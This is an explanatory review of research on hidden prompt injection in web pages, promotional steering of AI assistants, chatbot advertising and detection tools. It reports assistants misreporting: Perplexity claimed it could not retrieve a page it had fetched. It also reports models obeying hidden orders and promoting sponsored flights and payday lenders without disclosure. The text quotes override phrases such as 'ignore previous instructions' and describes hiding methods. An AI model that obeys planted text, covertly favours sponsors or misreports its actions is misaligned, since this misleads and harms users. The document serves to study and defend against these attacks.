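*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test by Investigate Europe, a team of journalists. The team asked seven chatbots in ten European countries for casinos, using each country's language. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence.

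In some of their questions, the reporters asked for casinos that don't check a customer's age, or for the top ten outside Gamstop, the British scheme through which problem gamblers can block themselves from licensed sites. All seven chatbots answered the Gamstop question with sites that might get around the block. A licensed casino would have been the wrong answer to that question, so the three-quarters figure partly reflects what the reporters asked for. But chatbots also recommended unlicensed casinos when asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT named ten casinos, all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos.

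The reporters did not identify a hidden prompt behind any of these answers. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told them that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages to capture search results, and that models learn the operators' marketing language in training. An assistant could also repeat this language from visible pages it retrieves. If most pages about casinos without identity checks come from people who profit from them, even a faithful summary will be promotional.

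This explanation makes any single recommendation weak evidence that the hidden text works. Suppose an assistant would name a particular casino in 10% of answers because of visible promotion alone, and in 12% if the hidden blocks also worked. An answer that names the casino is then only 1.2 times as likely if the blocks work. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that they work should raise that to about 55% after seeing such an answer. Wording similar to the hidden blocks' promise of fast payouts wouldn't add much evidence, because casinos' visible advertisements make the same promise.

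### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The easiest check is to ask assistants for casinos in each of the 13 languages and see whether any of the three websites appears among the sources. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of planted pages in AI search, records separately whether a planted page reaches the model's context and whether the model then visibly carries out the planted task. The casino blocks contain no task, so only the first outcome is easy to observe. If the provider's records showed that the pages never reached the context, the hidden text could not have influenced those answers directly. The sources shown to users are weaker evidence because they can be incomplete.

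Even if an assistant cited one of the pages, that would not prove the page influenced its answer. In the study of the Chinese network, assistants named the client in 59% of answers when a cited page mentioned it and in 15% when none did. The difference may not be an effect of the articles, because a well-known brand gets more mentions on cited pages and in answers whether or not it pays for articles. Tang and colleagues also found no relationship between how many articles a client had published and how often the assistants named it. They describe their results as associations and do not claim that the articles caused the recommendations.

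An unusual phrase or promotional code could provide better evidence. If an answer contained a code that appeared only in the hidden blocks, the assistant must have got it from them, directly or through a copy. Copies can make the source hard to identify. When Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated a bicycle maker's slogan that ranked the brand as "king" of its category, it cited two pages that shared a passage of 2,630 characters, and Tang and colleagues could not tell which page had supplied the claim. Affiliates may also use the same code in visible advertising, in which case it would not show that the assistant had used the hidden blocks.

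A paired test with saved pages, like those in the SIREN study, would measure the direct effect of the hidden text. The experimenter would delete the invisible blocks from one copy of the search results. Visible promotion and anything the model learned in training would be the same for both copies. Reliably distinguishing 12% from 10%, with the usual statistical thresholds, would require about 3,800 answers for each version.

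A test on saved pages would miss any effect the blocks have indirectly, through search rankings. To include that effect, investigators could record live recommendations of the promoted casinos, and of similar casinos that the blocks never promoted, before and after the sites' owners removed the blocks. Suppose the share of answers recommending the promoted casinos fell from 12% to 7%, while the share recommending the others fell from 10% to 9%. The other casinos' drop suggests that one point of the five-point fall would have happened anyway, which leaves four points that the blocks may explain. If the live test showed an effect but the saved-page test did not, the blocks most likely worked as ordinary link spam.

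Turning off web search would help test whether the recommendations come from training. If an assistant still recommended the same casinos, it would not need to read any web page, or any hidden text, to do so. If it stopped, the recommendations would depend on retrieval, and comparing results with and without the hidden blocks would then show how much of the effect came from text that visitors could not see.

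## How common hidden prompts are and how often models obey them

Unit 42 found the casino blocks on three websites, too few to show how many other pages carry hidden prompts. In April 2026 two teams published much larger searches. Both used Common Crawl, a free archive that saves copies of two to three billion web pages a month. Together they found that hidden prompts are rare and that few promote anything. But both teams searched for well-known phrases that give an AI model orders, so their results provide little evidence about hidden text that makes claims.

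### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com). They started with phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass through the text, because checking each page for one phrase at a time would have taken far too long.

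The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them harmless, since tutorials on prompt injection contain the same words as attacks. The researchers extracted the 1,000 characters around each match, grouped matches with the same surrounding text, and judged whether the text instructed an AI system or only discussed such instructions. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without inspection, reasonably assuming that tutorials don't appear there. Two reviewers divided the remaining matches and cross-checked a sample of 200 labels from each. They confirmed 12,075 prompts, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

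About eight pages per million in the archive contained one of these prompts. An assistant that read ten pages chosen at random from the archive would have roughly one chance in 12,000 of encountering one. Assistants don't choose pages at random, though, and the rate varied with a site's popularity and type. It was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Shopping and job sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular ones.

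Counting pages also overstates how many people use hidden prompts, since a site's operator can add one to thousands of pages by changing a single setting. Operators placed 81% of the confirmed prompts, on only 179 hosts. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and other user posts.

### Mostly vandalism and keep-out signs

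Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 prompts by searching for their phrases directly in Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for servers. Because of this search method, the added prompts cannot be used to estimate how common hidden prompts are, but they bring the collection for study to 15,387 prompts on 2,042 hosts.

More than half of these prompts are meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by telling them to output random numbers or nonsense. Many others forbid copying, or ask automated visitors to include a code word that would expose them. About one in ten is meant to improve the reputation of a product, page or person. The table breaks down this last group, and its rows overlap because one prompt can have several aims.

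| What the prompt asks for | Prompts | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of a product or other content | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Citation of the page as a source | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| A positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| A link to a chosen site (backlink) | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Preference for a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |
| Any of these | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |

Even if all 1,006 pages with product promotion came from Common Crawl, they would be fewer than one in a million of its pages. The figure for forced citations comes almost entirely from one website, which put the same message on 540 pages. The message called each page the authoritative source on its subject and told AI systems to trust no other.

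The template closest to a hidden link recommendation orders the model to ignore its instructions, tell the user to visit a different website and then stop. The researchers found 1,262 copies, all on one host. That is more than the total in the product promotion row, so they must have counted at least some of the copies elsewhere, probably in a catch-all category for orders whose purpose was unclear. Adding every copy to the promotional group would raise its share of the collection from 10% to as much as 18%, but would add at most one host. Because a single website can change the share that much, the number of hosts is a better guide to how widespread promotion is.

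### Where the prompts sit and how long they stay

Half of the prompts in the combined collection never reach the body of the web page at all:

| Hiding place | Share of 15,387 prompts |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 51% |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 30% |
| Structured data | 13% |
| Comments | 4% |
| Page metadata | 1% |

The share for headers is about 45% in Common Crawl alone, and including Censys and Shodan inflates it. One template, an order to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, accounts for half of the hosts in the collection, and nearly all its copies seem to be in the same header field. Fetching software often discards headers, so many of these prompts will never reach a model.

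In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages in a browser to find out how many of the prompts in ordinary HTML were invisible. Visitors could see 5% of these prompts, and styling hid 59%. Most of the rest had disappeared from the page. The most common hiding method was low contrast between text and background, followed by covering the text with another element. However, the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible web design. Medium-grey text on white can fall below that ratio and still be readable, so some of the "hidden" prompts may only have been faint.

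Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with a saved copy, 93% had already contained a prompt three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. Many of the surviving prompts were therefore old, but the figures don't measure how long a new prompt usually lasts, because the sample excluded any that a site had removed before October 2025. By the browser check in January, about a third of the prompts in ordinary HTML had gone. Some had been in job advertisements or other listings that had since closed.

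### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google describes a similar search of several editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then judged whether each match fitted the rest of the page or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. Most of the prompts fell into five groups:

- harmless pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone
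- helpful guidance for AI systems that summarize the page
- search engine optimisation, which asks assistants to promote one business over others
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- malicious prompts, which try to steal data or delete files

Hidden prompts in the second group don't necessarily work against the reader. One website used a prompt meant to add relevant context to AI summaries, and Google considered this benign. But Google warned that a similar instruction would be malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to another company's site.

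Google reports that the number of malicious prompts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure does not cover promotional prompts, which Google puts in a separate category, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists search manipulation among the malicious ones. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 prompts to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and part of it may reflect changes in which pages the archive saved. On promotion, Google says only that it has started to see more sophisticated attempts, including one that an automated optimisation tool seemed to have written.

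The two scans also don't show how organised the use of hidden prompts is. Google mostly saw individual site owners playing pranks or running experiments. Forcepoint, a security company that published its findings the same week, thought that identical templates on several domains suggested organised tools. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, just 54 templates account for 95% of the prompts. That fits Forcepoint's explanation, but people copying one another's pranks could also produce this pattern.

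### What a search for phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the prompts they found tell the model to drop its current task, but this is largely because they searched for "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. Such a search would miss the hidden casino advertisements, or a line of white text that only ranked one camera first. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound and note that it leaves out prompts in other languages, disguised text and images.

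Common Crawl could also miss prompts because of cloaking, in which a site sends different text to different visitors. To look for this, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested the same pages in October 2026 as an ordinary browser and under 15 other identities, including the name that ChatGPT's page fetcher uses. Of 4,705 popular sites, only four addressed AI systems in text that was missing from the browser's copy. A phrase search of the copies sent to AI agents matched 77 sites, and 76 of those sent browsers the same text. Cloaking therefore probably explains few of the missing prompts on popular sites. However, the researchers could not send requests from an AI company's own network, so they would have missed any site that cloaked only for verified visitors.

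They found much more steering in llms.txt, a public file that some websites use to describe themselves to AI systems. Of 6,648 popular domains, 17% had one, and about 70 sites used it to influence what models say. Some told models how to describe the company or to prefer its pages to outside sources. Others named products to recommend when a user made a general request. These are borderline hidden prompts because anyone can open the file, but few people do.

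The 70 sites are about 1% of those domains, while the phrase search of Common Crawl found prompts on about 11 hosts per million. The comparison is rough because one study covered popular domains and the other covered a large part of the web, but the nearly thousandfold difference shows how much estimates depend on what researchers count.

Counts are very low under a stricter definition, even in places meant for machines. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Headers on 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, but over 90% of those sites pointed to another resource, usually an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites tried to inject orders, 22 of them as pranks. The company's later scan of llms.txt files on 113,457 sites found two injection attempts. Polite requests to recommend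 a product probably weren't counted as injection attempts.

### 5,200 summaries

To measure how often models obey hidden prompts, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different prompts from their collection, along with a page containing each one. They gave each page, in four formats, to 13 models and asked for a summary, then inspected the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

The models followed the prompt in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. Plain text is the most relevant format for a shopper's assistant, because text extraction produces something close to it. The table combines all four formats.

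| Models | Trials | Followed the prompt | Pointed out the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The closed models, whose makers do not release the weights, were GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance. They followed the hidden prompts in five answers, or 0.6%. The study's most widely quoted figure, 8% for small models, covers only plain text, so comparing it with that 0.6% exaggerates the difference, making it look 13-fold. On plain text, the other three groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of prompts, so the small models followed them two to three times as often.

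In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway. One of these answers switched to German, as the prompt instructed. Howard saw much the same behavior with the hidden algebra problem. An answer can therefore warn about a hidden prompt and still be influenced by it.

The low rates do not show how well hidden promotion works. Most of the collection consists of crude orders, such as to print one word five million times, and only about a tenth is promotional. The researchers also counted a prompt as successful when the model followed it instead of summarizing the page. A seller only needs the model to describe one product a little more favorably while still doing its task. Summarizing a single page also doesn't involve comparing competing products. When a shopper asks for the best of six cameras, a slight change in how the model describes one may decide which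 comes first.

### Twelve assistants and a pair of earbuds

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a test of finished products, which have filters and instructions that a bare model lacks. In June 2026 the testers invented a brand of wireless earbuds and wrote a page of community reviews for it. Far off the screen, they placed instructions for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and end their answer with a code. In the visible text, they included an unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months.

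The testers gave each assistant its own copy of the page, with its own code, at an address that nothing linked to. They pasted the address into the chat and asked what a buyer should know. The server's log showed which assistants had fetched the page, and a code in an answer would prove that the assistant had obeyed the hidden prompt.

Mistral's assistant obeyed the hidden prompt. It summarized the reviews sensibly, including the battery complaint, then added that the earbuds were the best available and gave the code. Claude, Grok and Kimi refused and warned the user about the page.

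In the published result, one of twelve assistants obeyed the hidden prompt. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page, so they couldn't have obeyed it, and leaving them out gives a fairer figure of one in nine, or 11%. With so few assistants, and a single run for nearly all of them, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. The prompt was also deliberately blatant and contradicted the reviews around it.

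Nearly all the assistants rejected the order, but all eight that answered from the page repeated the unsupported battery claim. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE presented it as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek described it as unverified or anecdotal. The ninth, Perplexity, said it could not retrieve the page, although the log showed that it had, and then mentioned the battery problem in its suggested follow-up questions. The claim was visible and was the only information anywhere about an invented product, so assistants might well repeat a hidden claim about a real product less often.

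### Have models outgrown hidden prompts?

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, a 2025 article by the search consultant Myriam Jessier, argues that AI companies' filters now stop hidden prompts. It relies mainly on Microsoft, Google and Meta's own descriptions of their filters, which show that the filters exist but not how often they work. Jessier also asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarize a page with a hidden order to print "cabbage" five million times, and neither obeyed it. No assistant could have written an answer that long, so the order was easy to ignore. Jessier concedes that white text still seems to work on some software that reviews academic papers.

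Later evidence is stronger, and for blunt orders it mostly supports Jessier. Closed models rarely followed such orders in the summary trials, and eight of the nine assistants that read the earbuds page did not obey. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. A seller who hides a blunt order today will probably gain nothing, and the assistant may tell customers that the page is trying to manipulate it.

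In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. One reason is that whether a model obeys a hidden prompt depends on what the user has asked for. Andrews tested three Claude models with instructions hidden in HTTP headers, and by default the models did not act on the instructions. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. People make such requests for ordinary reasons, such as wanting an assistant to work through an installation guide.

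Jessier writes that a hidden command now "gets treated as regular words, not as orders to follow". That defence would stop an order to recommend a certain camera, but not a hidden sentence calling it the best of the year, which can influence the model even when treated as regular words. Caville and colleagues found that such claims generally worked better than orders.

The experiment with llms.txt files shows a similar weakness. Chen, Chen and Karray took 66 of the instructions websites had published there and wrote 118 questions whose answers the instructions might change. Six open models answered each question with and without the instruction. Their answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when it was present and 50.0% when it was absent. The instructions therefore had an effect of about seven percentage points, much smaller than the 57% compliance rate alone would suggest. Warning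 the models that the retrieved text was untrusted lowered both rates but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points.

Most of the models in the SearchGEO experiment resisted hidden claims. It is unknown how many web pages contain such claims, because neither of the April scans looked for them. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisible text as a warning sign, which could find hidden claims as well as hidden instructions. This would also flag honest pages with hidden menus, so someone would still have to decide which hidden text was promotional.

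## Paid and undisclosed advertising inside chatbot answers

Hidden prompts come from outsiders, who have to get their text into a model's input. The company that runs an assistant, its operator, already writes the instructions at the start of every conversation, so it can sell influence much more easily. It can show a labelled ad beside the answer, as OpenAI and Google do. It could also tell the model to promote a product within the answer without disclosing the promotion to the user. Researchers have built chatbots that do this, and their experiments are the best evidence of how people respond when an assistant's advice favours a seller.

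### Labelled ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August.

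OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says ads may appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. Each ad is a card below ChatGPT's response, labeled as sponsored. It shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a format, added in October, that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image.

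Advertisers can write "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. Like a hidden prompt, a context hint is text that a seller writes for a machine, but it goes to the system that picks ads instead of the model that writes the answer. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says that a relevance-weighted, second-price auction then chooses among the eligible ads. OpenAI doesn't give the formula. In the usual version of such an auction,

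score = bid × relevance

and the winner pays only as much as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a camera shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a rival bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The rival wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0/0.8 = $2.50. OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets the conversation, runs the auction and serves the ad. The ads therefore depend on the conversation, but OpenAI promises that they don't influence it, and by default ChatGPT cannot see them. A user who wants to discuss an ad can select "Ask ChatGPT", which shares it with the model. OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence over those answers either. But the advertiser's text is then in the context, and a model that accepts false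 claims from web pages might also accept them from an ad, although the user has seen the ad too.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September. Clicking an ad opens a chat with an agent that a business sponsors. All the advice in that chat may favour the business, though the user must click an ad to reach it.

Google started showing ads with its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. It also shows ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft shows ads in Copilot and that Perplexity has dropped them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), from the marketing blog KampaignLab, found ads on 29% of commercial queries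 in AI Mode and 26% in ChatGPT. Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reports that many of the ads in Google's AI answers are in clothing and electronics, so a shopper asking about cameras is quite likely to see one.

### Can users tell whether the answer is independent?

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. Users can check the labels, but NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that people without access to the training data or fine-tuning cannot audit whether answers subtly favour one product.

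KampaignLab found that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer their ad appeared beside. That fits OpenAI's promise but is weak evidence for it, because the other 12% might be cited more often than they would have been without paying. A better test would be to measure how often assistants cite businesses before and after they start advertising, and compare the change with any change for similar businesses that don't advertise.

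Outsiders have had more success studying who sees the ads. Four researchers created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that those with lower-income profiles were more likely to get ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This finding doesn't show whether the answers themselves are slanted.

OpenAI also reports, in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that the ads have had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about the labelled cards, but those measures could miss slanted answers, because an experiment at the University of Michigan suggests that users might like slanted answers just as much as neutral ones.

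### The Michigan chatbot

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product promotion into its replies. The paper came out in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. The results cover 179 people in the United States. The researchers had told them that the study was assessing a chatbot's personality. Each person used a version with no ads, with unlabeled ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people.

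The whole session, including the survey questions, took about half an hour. The instructions suggested spending about two minutes on each of four tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then three minutes using the chatbot freely. The software worked out the topic of each request and built a profile of the user. It picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic, and the model was instructed to mention it subtly where relevant. No brand had paid for the mentions, which averaged about eight per conversation.

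Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people who got ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of the people whose replies carried the advertising label said they hadn't noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. More people than that asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them.

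People rated the replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than the replies with no ads. The version running on GPT-4o got the highest ratings. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When the researchers asked about the idea of advertising in chatbot replies, people in every group called it intrusive and worried about manipulation. An operator that relied on user ratings would have no warning of a problem, and might even conclude that the unlabelled ads had improved the product.

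The reason the ads raised the ratings is unclear. A named product may make advice seem more specific. With around 30 people in each group, chance could also account for part of the difference. However, a language model that the researchers used as a judge on a separate set of questions scored the version with ads lower in every category.

The experiment is less informative about choices, because nobody bought anything. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin write that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions, but people are not always good at judging what influenced them. The chat records, which are firmer evidence, show that 27 of the 119 people who got ads asked the chatbot about an advertised product or brand. Only seven of all 179 participants clicked on any link in a reply. Few of the tasks involved shopping, so this probably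 underestimates c, the share of recommended links that users click. Still, it suggests that a seller can get an assistant to mention a product without getting many visitors.

### A fifth of the books

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

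| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

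The detection score is the share of sponsored products among those a person named as promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot tried to persuade without disclosure, only 22% of participants reported bias, though those who did usually named the sponsored books.

The model's words mattered far more than the order of the books. Putting sponsored books first in the chat raised their share to about 7 percentage points above chance, while active persuasion raised it to about 41. Hiding the intention halved the effect but also halved the detection score, so an operator who feared getting caught might still choose to hide it.

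With labels, the rate fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even though the researchers had also warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products. These ads differ from the cards in ChatGPT, where the label applies to a separate box and the model doesn't promote the product. The result gives some reason to think that this separation protects users more than the label does, and that adding a "Sponsored" tag to slanted advice would not fix it.

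It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. People may also resist persuasion more when they are spending £800 on a camera than when they are choosing a free book.

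In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model sees a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. Two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline, the open models still brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time, and in most of those cases they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly.

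No people took part in this test, so it shows only that many models will follow such an instruction. They also follow worse ones. When the operator's instructions told them to promote payday lenders, the open models did so in 96% of trials with a user in financial distress, and the two OpenAI models did so in all of them. Maier and colleagues counted these cases by searching for lenders' names and similar words, which could also pick up warnings, but their check of a sample suggested that few mentions were warnings.

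When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the others. The table showed both prices side by side, which left little reason to recommend the more expensive flight. This would probably work less well against a hidden prompt, because the assistant would build the table from the pages it had read. If one of them contained an invented rating, like the tour operator's in the SIREN study, that rating could appear in the table.

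Both studies gave the sponsor an advantage that an outsider lacks, because the operator's instructions governed the whole conversation. A line of white text on one page competes with the other pages and with those instructions. The 61.2% figure therefore indicates how far people follow an assistant that has been instructed to sell them something, and it is probably too high for an assistant that has only picked up a false claim.

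### From the cinema to the context

The fear of advertising that people cannot perceive goes back to 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed messages during films at a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for the audience to notice. The messages told people to drink Coca-Cola and eat popcorn. Vicary said Coca-Cola sales had risen by about 18% and popcorn sales by more than half. He never reproduced the result, and in 1962 he admitted the experiment had been a gimmick to attract customers to his failing business.

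Later researchers found that such messages can have a small effect in some circumstances. In 2006 the psychologists Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus repeatedly showed people the name of a brand of iced tea for about a fortieth of a second. The flashes made people more likely to choose that drink over mineral water immediately afterwards, but only if they were already thirsty. Claims of larger effects have fared poorly in tests. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes with inaudible messages and swapped some of the labels. The messages had no effect, but many listeners believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

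Hidden prompts resemble Vicary's messages in that people cannot notice them. People can usually discount an advertisement because they know who is speaking and why, but they cannot discount a message they don't perceive.

A flashed message is weak because viewers take in very little of it. A model, however, processes all of a hidden prompt, which can run to several paragraphs with prices, arguments and a link. The shopper then reads an explicit recommendation in ordinary type. The weak results for subliminal advertising are therefore no reason to expect hidden prompts to be weak. Unlike Vicary's audience, the shopper also sees a claim that can be checked. Looking up the camera's price elsewhere may expose a bad recommendation even if nobody ever finds the white text.

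An AI assistant with secret instructions from its operator is like a salesperson on an undisclosed commission, while one that repeats a recommendation from a hidden prompt is more like an honest salesperson misled by a forged brochure.

### Who pays and who can refuse

| | Labelled ad | Undisclosed operator ad | Third-party hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The advertiser pays the operator | The advertiser pays the operator, or the operator promotes its own products | The seller pays for the page, a marketer or a hacked site, and the operator gets nothing |
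| Who knows | Everyone involved | The operator, and usually the advertiser | Whoever planted the text, and perhaps the seller |
| Who can refuse | The operator can reject the ad, and the user can hide it or choose an ad-free plan | The operator can refuse, but the user doesn't know there is anything to refuse | The operator can filter the text, and the site's owner can delete it if they find it |
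| Who can be held to account | The advertiser and the operator, both of them named | The operator, if its instructions or contracts come to light | The seller, if anyone can trace the text to them |

ChatGPT users on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. They can see this trade-off and decide whether to accept it. With a hidden prompt, even the operator may never know that the assistant is promoting particular links, and so may never get to decide whether to allow it.

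The operator's interests also differ, because it would earn money from undisclosed ads until someone exposed them, while hidden prompts bring sellers traffic that it could have sold. The seller in the first section's invented example gained 10,000 extra visits a year from one line of white text. At OpenAI's suggested bids, that many clicks could cost up to $30,000 to $50,000, and the seller would get only a card below the answer, since OpenAI says it does not sell places in the answer itself. An operator with an advertising business therefore has a commercial reason to keep hidden prompts out, as well as a duty to its users.

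Hidden prompts are the hardest case for accountability because whoever benefits from a prompt may not have written it. In the ETH tests with news sites, one page could promote another without appearing in the answer, and Unit 42 could not tell who had placed the casino blocks. By contrast, a chatbot operator that slanted its own answers would leave a trail of instructions, contracts and payments, and its staff would know about them.

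Some paid advertising now reaches the model directly. AI agents use outside tools through a standard called MCP, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tools whose responses contain ads. An advertiser may pay for such an ad openly, but the ad enters the agent's context along with the data the agent requested, and the user may see only the agent's conclusion. The researchers took care that no model acted on the text they collected, because it could contain instructions.

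## Detecting hidden text and auditing recommended links

Investigators can look for a hidden prompt's text or for its effect on the assistant's answers. Software is already good at finding hidden instructions, as long as it sees the same page as the assistant. Claims, whether hidden or visible, are much harder to judge by their wording. The best test for them is to remove the suspect text and see whether the recommendations change.

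### Comparing the text with a picture of the page

A filter that reads only extracted text cannot tell a hidden prompt from the same words quoted openly in an article about prompt injection. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, addressed this with a tool that checks the extracted text against a picture of the page. It handles web pages and PDFs in five steps:

1. It splits the document into blocks, such as the text inside one HTML element.
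2. It compares each block with ten typical phrases, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". A small language model measures similarity in meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
3. If a block contains a suspicious phrase, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and makes an image of that area.
4. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of words back into text, on the image.
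5. It lists the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports a hidden prompt.

Suppose a camera review contains a line of white text telling AI readers to ignore their instructions. Text extraction returns the words, but OCR finds only a blank rectangle, so the tool reports the line. If a security article prints the same sentence in black, OCR can read it and the tool doesn't report it. The image given to OCR has to be small, because otherwise a visible copy of the sentence elsewhere on the page could make the hidden copy seem legible.

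Comparing a document's text with OCR of its rendered image works regardless of how someone hid the text. White letters, tiny letters, text behind a picture, text off the page and fonts with blank letters all produce an image without the words. OCR can read almost-white text on a white background that a person would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

### 113 hidden prompts and three false alarms

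Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test files, covering nine ways of hiding text | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt, mostly CVs and research papers | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3 |

All three flagged conference papers were false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.092%. OCR had misread non-English letters in two of them and very small print in the third.

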